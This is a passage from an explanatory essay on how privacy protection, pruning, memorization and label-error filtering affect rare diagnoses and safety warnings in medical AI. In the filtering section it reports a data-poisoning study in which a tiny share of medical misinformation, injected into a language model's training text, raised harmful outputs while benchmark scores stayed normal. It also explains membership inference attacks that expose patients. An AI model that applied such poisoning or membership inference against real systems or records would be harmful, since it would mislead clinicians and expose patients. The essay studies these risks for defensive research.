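The results in the low-noise column are harder to reconcile with the idea that privacy itself did the damage. An epsilon above 150,000 doesn't constrain a model at all, yet the X-ray network already performed no better than chance. As with the rare digit 8 in Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's experiment, the training method reduced accuracy far more than the privacy guarantee required. Suriyakumar and colleagues also concluded that a larger dataset doesn't help, because the X-ray dataset was five times the size of the intensive-care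 one and its model did worse. But the two experiments also differed in the kind of data, the network and the number of labels, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

They then asked whether private models hold up better when hospital data change over time, as some theory predicts. They trained on one year of records and tested on later years, including 2009, after the hospital had switched its record software. Private training gave no general benefit. Accuracy in predicting death did drop less across the switch under strict privacy, but those models were already close to chance and had little accuracy to lose.

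In their last test, Suriyakumar and colleagues estimated how much each group of training patients helped or hurt predictions for other patients. In the logistic regression for deaths, patients who had died were the helpful group without privacy, with an average influence of 2.28, compared with −1.07 for survivors. Under strict privacy, the average influence of patients who had died fell to 0.04. The researchers also report that strict privacy changed the most helpful training group for Black test patients from Black patients to white patients. This claim is shakier, because under strict privacy the average influence on Black patients was −0.40 for white patients and 0.12 for Black patients, and both varied so much between patients that neither average means much.

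The usual fairness measures detected almost none of this. The gap in accuracy between Black and white patients barely changed, because the predictions had become poor for everybody.

### Why later X-ray models lost less

Four years later, Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024) got very different results in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*. They trained a network on 153,502 chest X-rays from a German hospital, after pretraining it on X-rays from another hospital. Its AUC was 89.7% without differential privacy, 87.4% at ε = 7.89 and 83.1% at ε = 0.29. They also trained a network, without pretraining, to detect pancreatic cancer from 975 abdominal CT scans. Its AUC was 99.7% without differential privacy, 99.3% at ε = 8 and 86.8% at ε = 0.29. At the strictest setting, AUC fell by about 13 points on the small dataset and by less than 7 on the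 large one.

*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models often stay clinically useful at an epsilon (ε) around 10, particularly in imaging. At an epsilon around 1, they often lose a lot of accuracy, and the loss is greater with small or mixed datasets. In one of the reviewed studies, which used skin photographs, accuracy was 69% without differential privacy, 61% at ε = 10 and about 43% at ε = 3.

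Dataset size and epsilon are only part of the explanation. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, varied the starting point while keeping the network design and the private training procedure the same. They used 591,884 X-rays from five datasets and asked the network to recognize five findings that all the datasets share. These are the average AUCs:

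| What the network had learned beforehand | No privacy | ε ≤ 1 | Worst age or sex group at ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 63.9 | 52.1 | 49.8 |
| Everyday photographs, with labels | 84.6 | 66.8 | 61.3 |
| Everyday photographs, without labels | 85.7 | 73.2 | 66.3 |
| Chest X-rays, with private pretraining | 84.4 | 77.2 | 69.7 |
| Chest X-rays, with ordinary pretraining | 87.1 | 82.1 | 78.2 |

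Without privacy, all four kinds of pretraining gave nearly the same result. Under strict privacy they were up to 15 points apart.

One of the five datasets is the X-ray collection on which Suriyakumar and colleagues' private network had scored 49%. The newer network reached 59% at ε ≤ 1 after pretraining on labeled everyday photographs, as theirs had, and 74% after pretraining on chest X-rays. The comparison with the earlier network is rough because the newer test covers five findings instead of 14, but it suggests that better training methods account for some of the improvement and the choice of pretraining images accounts for more.

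Pretraining on chest X-rays also made the loss from strict privacy depend much less on dataset size. The smallest dataset had 12,000 training X-rays, and the others had between about 78,000 and 138,000. When models were pretrained on labeled everyday photographs, strict privacy lowered performance by 29 points on the smallest dataset and 13 to 17 points on the others. With chest X-ray pretraining, the drops were about 4 points and 5 to 6 points, respectively. Training only a small set of added parameters, so that the noise affects fewer of them, roughly halved the remaining loss on the two datasets where the researchers tried it.

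These results are encouraging for common findings, but a small loss in performance here mostly means that the model needed to learn little from the private patients' records. The pretraining X-rays were labeled for the same five findings, so the network could already recognize them before training on any private records. In seven of the 100 private runs, the best model came from the first pass through the data, and later training only made it worse.

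The advantage of pretraining on chest X-rays also shrank when the test data came from a different setting. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues trained on four datasets and tested on the fifth. When the fifth came from intensive care, the network pretrained on chest X-rays had an AUC of 66.2% at ε ≤ 1, slightly below the 67.4% of the network pretrained on labeled photographs. Protecting the patients in the pretraining data as well, at an ε of about 8, lowered AUC by about 5 more points under private fine-tuning.

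### A small group is not a rare case

Private training did not consistently widen the accuracy gaps between patient groups. In the 2024 study by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, patients under 30 supplied only 4,279 of the training X-rays (2.8%), but they were the most accurately diagnosed age group at every privacy level. At ε = 0.29, their AUC fell by 5.2 points, compared with 6.9 for patients aged 80 and over, who supplied five times as many X-rays. The researchers think younger patients' X-rays are easier to read because they can hold the right position and have fewer other illnesses.

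Losses did not depend on how common a finding was, either. Congestion and fluid around the right lung each appeared in 3,275 of the 39,809 test X-rays, but at ε = 7.89 the loss was 3.8 points for congestion and 1.6 for the fluid. Findings that the network already detected less well tended to have larger losses.

But none of these findings was rare. The least common, fluid around the left lung, appeared in about one test X-ray in 15. With thousands of training examples for each finding, differences in difficulty could easily outweigh differences in frequency. Like Berrada and colleagues' comparison of patient groups, the study therefore provides very little evidence about a disease with 50 training examples. The wider literature also provides little evidence about rare diseases. Mohammadi and colleagues list five medical studies that measured fairness under differential privacy, all of which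 compared ages and sexes, and one of which also compared races.

In the 2026 study, the performance gap between the best and worst age bands widened slightly under strict privacy for three of the starting points. For example, it rose from 3.9 to 4.4 points after ordinary pretraining on chest X-rays. The gap narrowed for the network without pretraining, but only because that network was close to chance for every group. A narrow gap is therefore reassuring only if the worst group's accuracy is also acceptable.

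AUC can also hide poor performance on rare diseases. Suppose 100 of 100,000 patients have a disease, and a model flags 90 of them along with 5% of the healthy patients. Its AUC could be above 92%, yet 4,995 of its 5,085 alarms would be false. The area under the precision-recall curve is more sensitive to false alarms because it uses precision, the share of alarms that are right. By this measure, the network pretrained on chest X-rays fell from 57% to 49% under strict privacy, and the one pretrained on labeled photographs fell from 52% to 28%.

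### Rare diseases in pruned X-ray classifiers

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied much rarer findings in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?* They added labels for five rare findings, taken from radiologists' reports, to two chest X-ray collections. One collection had 112,120 X-rays and 20 labels, the other 257,018 X-rays and 19 labels. Each label had between under 100 and over 70,000 training examples. They trained 30 networks on each collection, pruned them by removing the smallest 5% to 95% of their weights, and measured average precision, which summarizes how well a model ranks true cases above false alarms.

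Average precision across all labels did not fall significantly until pruning had removed 65% of the weights in the smaller collection and 60% in the larger. Beyond that it fell steeply, and rare diseases were affected first. For each disease, the researchers recorded how much pruning lowered average precision by a fifth. The rank correlation between this threshold and the disease's frequency was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger. A correlation of 1 would mean that diseases reached the threshold exactly in order of rarity. Rare diseases also lost a larger share of their original precision at 95% pruning, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

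A disease's frequency did not fully explain how pruning affected it. Emphysema, in which the lungs' air sacs are damaged, is several times as common in the smaller collection as pneumomediastinum, or air trapped in the middle of the chest. From that difference alone, Holste and colleagues would have expected a dissimilarity score of about 0.58 between pruning's effects on the two, but the actual score was 0.18. The two findings often occur in the same patients, and in general, the more often two diseases occurred together, the more similarly pruning affected them. Perhaps the network recognizes such diseases partly through the same weights. If so, pruning may do less harm to recognition of a rare disease that usually accompanies a common one than to recognition of an equally rare disease that occurs alone, though the study did not test this directly.

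A rare disease can also be easy for an unpruned network to recognize. In the smaller X-ray collection, hernia is roughly a hundred times rarer than infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung. Yet Suriyakumar and colleagues' non-private network did best on hernia, with an AUC of 98%, and worst on infiltration, with 72%. A network can learn a distinctive disease from few examples, and a developer who tested only the unpruned network would have had no reason to worry about hernia.

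The researchers then picked out the 5% of test X-rays on which the original networks disagreed most with networks that had 90% of their weights removed. The five rarest diseases appeared 3 to 15 times as often in these X-rays as in the rest. X-rays showing four or more diseases appeared 3.2 times as often.

The effect on these X-rays would matter less if most of them were mislabeled. Six radiologists examined 120 of the affected X-rays and 120 others. They fully agreed with the label on 55% of the affected X-rays and 57.5% of the others, and they rated the affected ones as somewhat harder to diagnose and slightly poorer in quality. None of these differences was statistically significant, though a moderate difference could go undetected in a sample of this size. More notably, the radiologists often objected to the labels in both groups.

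Holste and colleagues suggest that developers could either give the affected X-rays more weight in training, as difficult and informative cases, or ignore them as noise. Their data support the first option, since rare diseases were heavily overrepresented in this group and, as far as the radiologists could tell, wrong labels were not. Discarding the whole group would remove many correct examples of the rarest diseases in the dataset. The study tested only one network design and one kind of compression, the removal of small weights from trained networks, so other kinds might do less harm.

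### The patients whom memorization exposes

Keeping those rare examples puts the privacy of the patients they came from at risk. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) measured this risk with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a person's record was in a model's training data. The attacker already has some or all of the record, submits it to the model and checks how confident the prediction is, because predictions tend to be more confident for records in the training data. Whether a successful attack harms the patient depends on the dataset. If a model was trained only on cancer patients, finding out that someone's record was in the training data reveals that the person has cancer.

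The researchers used seven medical datasets, including X-rays, mammograms, skin photographs, electrocardiograms and emergency-department records. On each they trained 200 models, with about half the patients in each model's training data. For every record they compared the confidence of the models that had trained on it with that of the models that hadn't:

$$\mathrm{AUC}(x)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{in}}-\mu_{\text{out}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{in}}^2+\sigma_{\text{out}}^2}}\right)$$

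μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the models' confidence (on a logit scale), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The result is the probability that a model trained on the record is more confident about it than a model trained without it. A value of 0.5 means the attacker can only guess, and 1 means the attacker always succeeds. A patient's score is the highest among that patient's records.

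Feldman's memorization score is closely related to how easily an attacker can tell whether a record was in the training data. In the earlier suxamethonium example, where the score was 0.88, an attacker who knows the patient's details could ask the model and guess "in the training data" whenever it answers "do not give". The guess would be right for 93% of the models trained on the record and wrong for 5% of the others. The difference between those two rates is the memorization score. A model that can answer correctly only because of one patient's record therefore always exposes that patient to this attack.

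On average across all patients in the audit, the attacks did little better than guessing, but every dataset contained a few patients for whom they worked very well. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*. The same objection applies to average accuracy when the errors fall on patients with rare conditions.

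Knolle and colleagues looked at which patients made up the most exposed 1% of records. Small groups were often overrepresented:

| Dataset | Group | Frequency among the most exposed 1%, relative to the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency records | Patients diagnosed with cancer | 1.2 times |
| Emergency records | Black patients | 1.3 times |
| Emergency records | Patients with Medicaid insurance | 2.3 times |
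| Mammograms | Extremely dense breasts | 8.6 times |
| Mammograms | Finding suspicious for cancer | 12.8 times |

The models in the two mammogram rows were trained to classify breast density. Extremely dense breasts were one of the classes they had to learn, so memorizing unusual examples may well have helped. The models never received the tumour findings, yet women with suspicious findings were exposed even though those findings were irrelevant to the task. This resembles Brown and colleagues' proofs, in which an accurate model has to store details it doesn't need. High exposure therefore doesn't show that a record is useful, since it can equally come from an outlier or a wrong label.

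The audit found a weak to moderate link between exposure and group size within each dataset, but it did not rank diseases by rarity. Knolle and colleagues combine their results with Feldman's theory when they write that a trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, "particularly for rare diseases". This is reasonable, but a direct test would have to compare the exposure of patients with common and rare diseases, then check how much performance the model loses without them.

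More accurate models also exposed more people. In the skin dataset, attacks on the smallest network did not succeed almost perfectly for any patient, but attacks on a much larger network that was also better at diagnosis did so for about one in ten. The researchers attribute this increase to model size. Model size cannot explain all of it, because the share rose from one in 1,000 to one in ten between two versions of the same network that took images of different sizes. More detailed images may give a network more information by which to recognize a patient.

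Differential privacy reduced the exposure, and stricter settings reduced it more. At ε = 1, some patients were still more exposed than the guarantee for a single record allows, because they had contributed several records. Protecting them would require a guarantee for each patient. Knolle and colleagues are optimistic that private models can come close to the accuracy of ordinary ones, citing Berrada and colleagues among others. This optimism is compatible with their warning about rare diseases only because the evidence for it concerns average accuracy and broad patient groups.

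### What medical language models memorize

For language models, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine Prevalence Characteristics and Implications*, measured verbatim memorization. They gave each model the opening of a training text and counted the text as memorized if the output contained 30 consecutive tokens of the original. They compared general models with versions that had trained further on medical text:

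| Training text | Length of prompt | General model | After medical training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 50 tokens | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| Abstracts of medical papers | 50 tokens | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Full medical papers | 50 tokens | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Notes from 10,000 hospital patients | 50 tokens | 0.0% | 2.3% |
| Notes from 10,000 hospital patients | 500 tokens | 7.2% | 28.2% |

The first three rows concern Meditron-7B, a medical version of the language model Llama 2. A version with ten times as many parameters memorized 21.8% of the guidelines. The last two rows concern a version of Llama 3 that the researchers fine-tuned to diagnose patients at Yale New Haven Health. Hospital notes are repetitive, so a model given a long prompt can reproduce some of the text without having trained on it, as the general model's 7.2% illustrates.

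Li, Qian and colleagues sort memorized content into three kinds. Beneficial memorization is accurate recall of medical knowledge, such as a guideline. Uninformative memorization is recitation of boilerplate. Harmful memorization is recall of patient details or of text specific to a particular dataset, such as the answer options of an exam question. They read 800 memorized passages from Meditron-7B and found 118 about drugs (including instructions and side effects), 39 about patient care and 28 about biomedical concepts. Another 192 were copies of a single disclaimer from a medical website.

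Harmful memorization was easy to find in the hospital model. Its 10,000 outputs contained 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the patients' notes, mostly dates and ages but also 901 names. The researchers had left identifying details in the training notes to see what the model would reproduce. Removing those details beforehand would not have solved the problem. In a sample of 200 outputs that overlapped with the notes, the researchers found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive items such as drug use, family circumstances and treatments.

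The same fine-tuning also improved the model's accuracy. Its first diagnosis was right for 54.8% of new patients, up from 48.6%. In a second model, memorization had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the training data, while diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Stopping early enough to avoid most of the memorization would therefore have meant accepting worse diagnoses. Between the seventh and tenth passes, memorization rose from 7.5% to 11.6% of texts and accuracy fell, so stopping at the seventh avoided both changes.

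Memorized text also persisted through later training. After fine-tuning on exam questions, Meditron-7B could still recite about 79% of the guideline passages it had memorized before when given short prompts, and about 93% when given long ones. For abstracts of medical papers, the share ranged from about 59% to 78%. The researchers report a figure of up to 87% for guidelines, which is the share of passages memorized at both stages among those memorized at either.

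The three categories work well for guidelines and disclaimers but badly for rare cases. Li, Qian and colleagues count treatment details as sensitive when a therapy is costly, rare or unique, but those details are often what would make a note worth learning from. If one patient's note contains the only report of a dangerous drug reaction, it is harmful for a model to recite the note but beneficial for it to apply the information about the reaction to other patients. Their test can't separate the two because it only measures whether the model reproduces the words.

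### From rare diagnoses to rare warnings

The medical evidence is fairly good that pruning harms performance on rare diagnoses before common ones, and that small patient groups are often overrepresented among the most exposed records. Whether privacy protections harm small groups depends on how the model was trained and whether the groups' cases resemble other people's.

Safety warnings could be harder or easier for a model to retain than rare diagnoses. An X-ray of a hernia contains a visible sign that ordinary X-rays lack, whereas a patient with a family history of malignant hyperthermia may look like any other surgical patient. But a language model can infer some warnings from general knowledge, which could make them easier to retain. Correlations measured on X-ray labels don't show which effect is larger.

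The language-model results leave a similar gap. The 118 drug passages came mostly from text that repeats the same phrasing across many pages, so they provide little evidence about an instruction that appears once. Zhang and Emami were interested in exact doses but tested their method on general questions about science and everyday reasoning. Increasing the pressure to memorize improved recall of text that occurred only once, but rare sequences remained harder to recall than frequent ones. They did not test whether a model would give the right dose, or withhold the wrong drug, when a doctor described a new patient.

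## Filtering wrong training data without discarding rare correct data

Unlike the methods discussed so far, filtering is meant to remove errors and keep rare correct warnings by judging whether each example is true. Most filters instead judge an example by how well it agrees with the rest of the data, so they may discard a rare correct case that disagrees with the rest as much as an error does.

### Why developers filter

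In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the training tokens in The Pile, a large public text collection, with medical misinformation. Models trained on the altered data were more likely to repeat medical errors but did as well as clean models on the benchmarks developers routinely use for medical language models. A review, *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, reports a 4.8% increase in harmful completions.

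Documents that make up a small share of a training collection can be a large share of its text on one subject. The paper's supplement shows that names of specific medications are among the rarest medical concepts in The Pile. Suppose a collection of a billion documents has 200 that mention a certain drug. Adding 100 false ones enlarges the collection by 0.00001%, but a third of the documents that mention the drug are now false. Eric Oermann, a neurosurgeon on the team, says in an article from NYU Langone that language models "heavily rely on unverified training data".

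Honest mistakes are common too. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (2026) reports annotation errors in about 42% of the examples checked in two datasets for translating English into formal logic. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of leading language models by 11 to 23 percentage points. Even an imperfect filter can be worthwhile because, according to *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025), wrong examples often do more harm than the extra data does good.

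### How detectors choose suspects

*Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (Brodley and Friedl, 1999) describes an approach that many later detectors share. Brodley and Friedl split the training data into parts, trained several learning algorithms on all the parts but one, and checked whether the classifiers gave the left-out examples their recorded labels. A majority filter removes an example when more than half of the classifiers disagree with its label, while a consensus filter removes it only when all of them do. On five datasets prone to labeling errors, filtering significantly improved accuracy when up to 30% of the labels were wrong.

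Brodley and Friedl warned that a filter can mistake an exception for an error. When data are scarce, they recommended the consensus filter, which removes an example only if every classifier disagrees with its label, although it keeps more errors. If three classifiers each have an independent 30% chance of misjudging a correct example, the majority filter removes it 22% of the time and the consensus filter 3%. For the suxamethonium warning, however, all three would have learned "suitable" from the same routine records. If each had a 95% chance of misjudging the warning, the consensus filter would remove it 86% of the time even if their mistakes were independent.

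Other detectors watch a single model as it trains. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, compute the model's average confidence in each recorded label:

$$\hat\mu_i=\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}p_e(y_i\mid x_i)$$

E is the number of passes through the data, and p_e is the probability the model gives the recorded label after pass e. The method also measures how much this probability varies between passes. An example with low confidence and little variation is "hard to learn", and such examples are often mislabeled.

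Two popular methods use similar signals. The area under the margin measures how far the model's score for the recorded label exceeds its highest score for any other label, averaged over training. Confident learning uses predictions on held-out examples to estimate how many labels in each class are wrong. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) explains that it then removes the examples whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability, those where another label's probability exceeds the recorded label's by the most, or only those that meet both conditions. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes a newer method that finds more errors than confident learning by looking for outliers in a network's internal representations. An unusual but correct example may also be an outlier there.

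Swayamdipta and colleagues tested average confidence by flipping 1% of the labels in WinoGrande, a set of fill-in-the-blank problems. A simple classifier that used only this measure separated the flipped labels from the others perfectly. It did less well on the original labels, where 67% of the examples it flagged in WinoGrande and 76% in a second dataset were mislabeled or ambiguous. The remaining quarter to a third had clear, correct labels. The artificial test was easier because the researchers flipped only examples that the model found easy, which probably had many similar examples to contradict the false label.

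The hard examples were also useful. A model trained on the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a separate test of similar problems, compared with 85.6% for a random third and 86.0% for the full dataset.

### Detectors and the memorization score

A cross-validated detector estimates one of the two probabilities in Feldman's memorization score, the probability that a model trained without an example would give its label. For the suxamethonium warning that probability was 5%, so the detector would flag it. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (George, Nodet and colleagues, 2024) surveys dozens of detectors, including some that compare models trained with and without an example and treat a large difference as a sign of error. That difference is essentially the memorization score, so removing the highest-scoring examples would remove true warnings along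 with errors.

George and colleagues acknowledge that when there are few similar examples and their labels differ, the data alone cannot distinguish an error from a rare useful case.

A definition of a wrong label can include labels that are correct but rare. George and colleagues count a label as wrong if its true probability, given the example's recorded features, falls below a chosen threshold. Suppose 1% of patients with identical recorded features react badly to a drug. With a threshold of 5%, an accurate label for one of those reactions counts as wrong. George and colleagues say their definition may not suit tasks where underrepresented cases matter.

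A filter that flags examples for disagreeing with the rest of the data also misses errors that follow the common pattern. *Classifying Long-tailed and Label-noise Data via Disentangling and Unlearning* (2025) examines one such error, where examples of rare classes receive the labels of common ones. If a clerk marks a susceptible patient "suitable" for suxamethonium, the record looks routine. The filter could therefore remove the true warning and keep the false record that contradicts it.

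### Small classes in benchmark tests

George and colleagues tested label-error detectors on 19 datasets of text and tables. Many of the wrong labels came from automatic rules, such as one that marked every film review containing a certain word as positive. The researchers scored each example, removed the least trusted ones and trained a new model on the rest.

Filtering usually improved the final model if the researchers tuned the filtering procedure on a correctly labeled validation set. When the validation set had the same kinds of errors as the training data, filtering did not improve the model, and tuning usually led to removing nothing. A developer therefore needs some trustworthy labels for automatic filtering to be of much use.

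Most detectors also removed a larger share of small classes than of large ones. How accurately a detector ranked errors was only mildly related to the quality of the final model, and George and colleagues suspect this is partly because the removals left the classes less balanced. But removing the same share of every class made no consistent difference.

Chibane, George and colleagues (2025), in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples*, trace part of the problem to models being underconfident about small classes. In a collection of text messages labeled by simple keyword rules, about 10% were spam. The five messages that an ordinary detector ranked most likely to be mislabeled were all labeled spam, and three of those labels were correct.

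Chibane and colleagues then calibrated the model, adjusting its confidence to match how often it was right on a separate set of examples. The most suspicious messages now included spam that the rules had labeled legitimate. Across the 19 datasets, calibrated detectors no longer removed small classes faster than other classes, and the final models improved. Calibration started to help with just a few dozen examples.

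This correction takes little compute and is useful for small classes, but it can't distinguish a true singleton from a false one. If the model gives the suxamethonium and rocuronium warnings the same confidence before calibration, it gives them the same confidence afterward. The tests also measured effects on whole classes, not on unusual examples within them.

### A filter with good overall results

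A filter can have a low overall error rate and still remove most of the rare correct examples. In an invented case, a dataset has 1,000,000 examples, of which 10,000 are wrong and 1,000 are rare and correct. The filter removes 90% of the wrong examples, 60% of the rare correct ones and 1% of the rest.

| | Before | Removed | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 10,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Rare and correct | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |
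| Other correct examples | 989,000 | 9,890 | 979,110 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 19,490 | 980,510 |

Errors fall from 1% of the data to about 0.1%, and the filter removes only about 1% of all correct examples, but only 400 rare correct cases remain. If future cases had the same mix and the filtering made the model get 60% of the rare ones wrong, its accuracy would fall by 0.06 percentage points, a drop that the benefit of removing 9,000 errors could easily hide.

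The damage depends on how many of the rare examples share the same warning. If each of the 1,000 contains a different warning, 600 warnings disappear. If there are 200 warnings with five examples each, and the filter removes examples independently, only about 16 warnings disappear. But examples of the same warning probably get similar scores, so the filter may remove all five. In the worst case, it would completely remove 120 of the 200 warnings.

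### Attempts to separate rare examples from wrong ones

D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021), in *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, tried to separate mislabeled examples from rare correct ones by giving the model more information about them. They used small photographs from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, gave 20% of them random labels, and tracked another 20% that were atypical but kept their original labels. In ordinary training, the model's confidence in the two groups increasingly overlapped, until it no longer distinguished them.

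The researchers then added flipped and cropped versions of the photographs. Confidence in the atypical photographs rose, while confidence in the random labels stayed low. The two groups separated most clearly when the researchers altered only the 20% of photographs with the lowest confidence. In one of the CIFAR-10 experiments, accuracy on new images was 72.1% without altered photographs, 77.0% when they altered all of them and 85.4% when they altered only the low-confidence ones. On CIFAR-100, altering all the photographs gave higher accuracy than altering only the low-confidence ones.

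The method probably works because most of the randomly labeled photographs resemble many correctly labeled ones. The false rocuronium warning has no similar correct examples, so a model would learn ten rewordings of it as easily as ten rewordings of the true suxamethonium warning.

Independent labels for the same kind of case are more informative. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (Liu, 2021) analyses loss correction, which adjusts training for an estimated rate of labeling errors. When there are two possible labels, the correction pushes the model towards the label that most copies of an example carry, which helps if that label is right and does harm otherwise. If each label has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 10% of the time with three labels, 6% with five and 2% with nine. An example with only one label has no others to compare it with, so the model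 learns that label even if it is wrong.

Liu adds that rare examples may have more errors because people find them harder to recognize. The remedy is therefore least reliable for rare examples, which may need it most. This argument about majorities doesn't rely on Feldman's faulty theorem, although Liu's estimates of lost accuracy do.

Some methods correct a suspect label instead of deleting the example. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, object that filters throw away correct labels, and they replace each label with a mixture:

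$$y^*=w\,\tilde y+(1-w)\,\hat y$$

Here ỹ is the recorded label, ŷ is the prediction of the models being trained, and w is the estimated probability that the recorded label is right. The method gives a low w to examples with a high loss. It improved results on several image datasets with artificial or real labeling errors.

Correcting a rare warning this way could be worse than deleting it. Suppose w is 0.1 and the models give "do not give" a probability of 5%. The new label is then 14.5% "do not give" and 85.5% "suitable", so the only example that recorded the danger now teaches the model that the drug is safe. Chen and colleagues did not test rare correct examples separately.

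### Quality filters and duplicate removal for web text

Most web text has no labels, so language model developers filter it in other ways. Some use simple rules, such as a minimum length. Others train a classifier to recognize pages that resemble a trusted collection, or drop text that a smaller language model predicts poorly.

These filters respond mainly to style and familiarity. A fluent article with false medical advice can pass, while a terse hospital notice full of drug names and abbreviations may fail. Developers often compare filters by training a model on each filtered dataset and testing it on benchmarks. In the experiment by Alber and colleagues, corrupted models did as well as clean ones, which suggests that these tests could miss medical misinformation. They could also miss the loss of a rare warning that no benchmark question covers.

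Developers also remove duplicates, which reduces verbatim memorization. Removing exact copies leaves at least one copy of every text, but a warning that appeared on fifty identical pages may then appear only once. Unless the developer kept a list of the sources, a later filter could not take into account that fifty websites had published the warning.

Removing near duplicates can delete a warning from the training data. Suppose a new edition of a 500-word drug leaflet adds a 20-word warning and changes nothing else. A common way to compare documents is to list every run of five consecutive words in each. The two editions share 492 of the 520 different runs, or about 95%. A program that treats anything above 80% as a duplicate would keep only one edition, which might be the old one without the warning.

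### Weighing the harm of each mistake

A developer who can't be sure about an example can still compare the consequences of keeping and removing it. Take a doubtful singleton with two possible answers, "do not give" and "suitable". Let q be the probability that its warning is right. If the developer keeps the record and the model learns it, the expected harm is (1 − q) times the harm of learning a false warning. If the developer removes the record and the model gives the common answer, the expected harm is q times the harm of missing a true warning. The developer should therefore keep the record if

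$$q\,H_{\text{missed}}>(1-q)\,H_{\text{false}},\qquad\text{or}\qquad q>\frac{H_{\text{false}}}{H_{\text{missed}}+H_{\text{false}}}$$

When the two harms are equal, q must exceed one half, which is the condition in Feldman's theorem about noisy labels.

| Harm of missing a true warning, compared with learning a false one | Keep the record if q exceeds |
|---|---|
| 100 times as great | 1% |
| 10 times as great | 9% |
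| Equal | 50% |
| One ninth as great | 90% |

In the earlier example of 98 correct and 198 false warnings, q is 33%, so the developer should remove all 296 if missing a true warning is as harmful as learning a false one. If missing a true warning is more than about twice as harmful, the developer should keep them all.

For suxamethonium, discarding a correct warning is worse than keeping a wrong one. A doctor who wrongly avoids the drug can usually give rocuronium instead, but a susceptible patient who receives it may die. If the second harm is 100 times greater than the first, even a warning with a 2% chance of being right is worth keeping.

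The false rocuronium warning is more dangerous because a doctor who believed it might give a susceptible patient suxamethonium instead, which could trigger the reaction. If learning this warning when it is false would do nine times as much harm as missing it when it is true, the developer should keep it only if q exceeds 90%. The two warnings look equally doubtful in the dataset, but the rule can treat them differently because the estimates of harm come from knowledge about the drugs.

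The rule still holds if the model might fail to learn a record the developer keeps, because this reduces the benefit and the risk in the same proportion. But the rule applies to each record separately. A model that learned 198 false warnings might lead doctors to ignore its warnings in general, including the 98 correct ones, so the harm of each false warning grows with the number of false warnings the developer keeps. A model might also extend a false warning to related drugs or to patients outside the group it describes.

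A third option is to have an expert check the record. If the expert is always right, this is worthwhile when the check costs less than the smaller of the two expected harms. Suppose missing a true warning does 100 units of harm, learning a false one does 10, and q is 10%. The expected harm is 9 from keeping the record and 10 from removing it, so a check is worth up to 9. If q is 90%, the expected harm from keeping the record is only 1, so a check is worth at most 1.

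### Evidence from outside the dataset

The harm-weighted rule needs an estimate of q, and counting similar records can't supply a different one for each of two equally isolated warnings. Outside evidence can. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{warning is right})}{\Pr(\text{evidence}\mid\text{warning is wrong})}$$

Here q′ is the probability after seeing the evidence. Suppose a second person labels the original case without seeing the first label, and writes a warning for 90% of cases that need one and 5% of cases that don't. If they also write the warning, the odds that it is right are multiplied by 18, and the probability rises from 33% to 90%. If they don't, it falls to 5%. A copy of the first label is equally likely whether the warning is right or wrong, so it doesn't change the probability.

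A developer can use provenance, the record of where an example came from, to separate warnings that otherwise look the same. Suppose 70 of the 296 warnings came from hospital pharmacies, and 60 of those were right. The other 226 came from internet forums, and 38 of those were right. A pharmacy warning then has an 86% chance of being right, and a forum warning has a 17% chance. If missing a true warning is as harmful as learning a false one, the developer should keep the pharmacy warnings and remove the forum warnings. If missing a true warning is ten times as harmful, the developer should keep both groups.

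Developers could also check training text against reference works such as biomedical knowledge graphs, which are databases of established relations between medical concepts such as drugs and diseases. Alber and colleagues used these graphs to screen their models' answers. This caught 91.9% of the harmful content, and their figures imply that about one flag in five was a false alarm. A match with the database is good evidence that a warning in the training text is right, but the lack of a match is weaker evidence that it is wrong, since a newly discovered reaction will not be in the database yet.

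### Language models and experts as checkers

A language model can check a label using what it learned from other text. In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a model a prompt that contains a document and its label, then have it label the document again. If the model doesn't repeat the label, they take this as a sign that the label is unreasonable and replace it with the model's answer. They designed the method for subjective judgments, such as which emotion a text expresses. It has the same weakness as other detectors for rare medical facts, because a model that has never encountered a drug reaction may reject an accurate report of it.

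A safer approach is to have the model compare a label with its source. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, used GPT-5.4 to check labels that had been taken from radiologists' written reports for a public collection of chest CT scans. The model read 24,434 reports and decided whether each mentioned any of 18 abnormalities. The researchers instructed it not to infer findings from general medical knowledge or from how common a finding is, so it should accept even a rare finding if the report states it.

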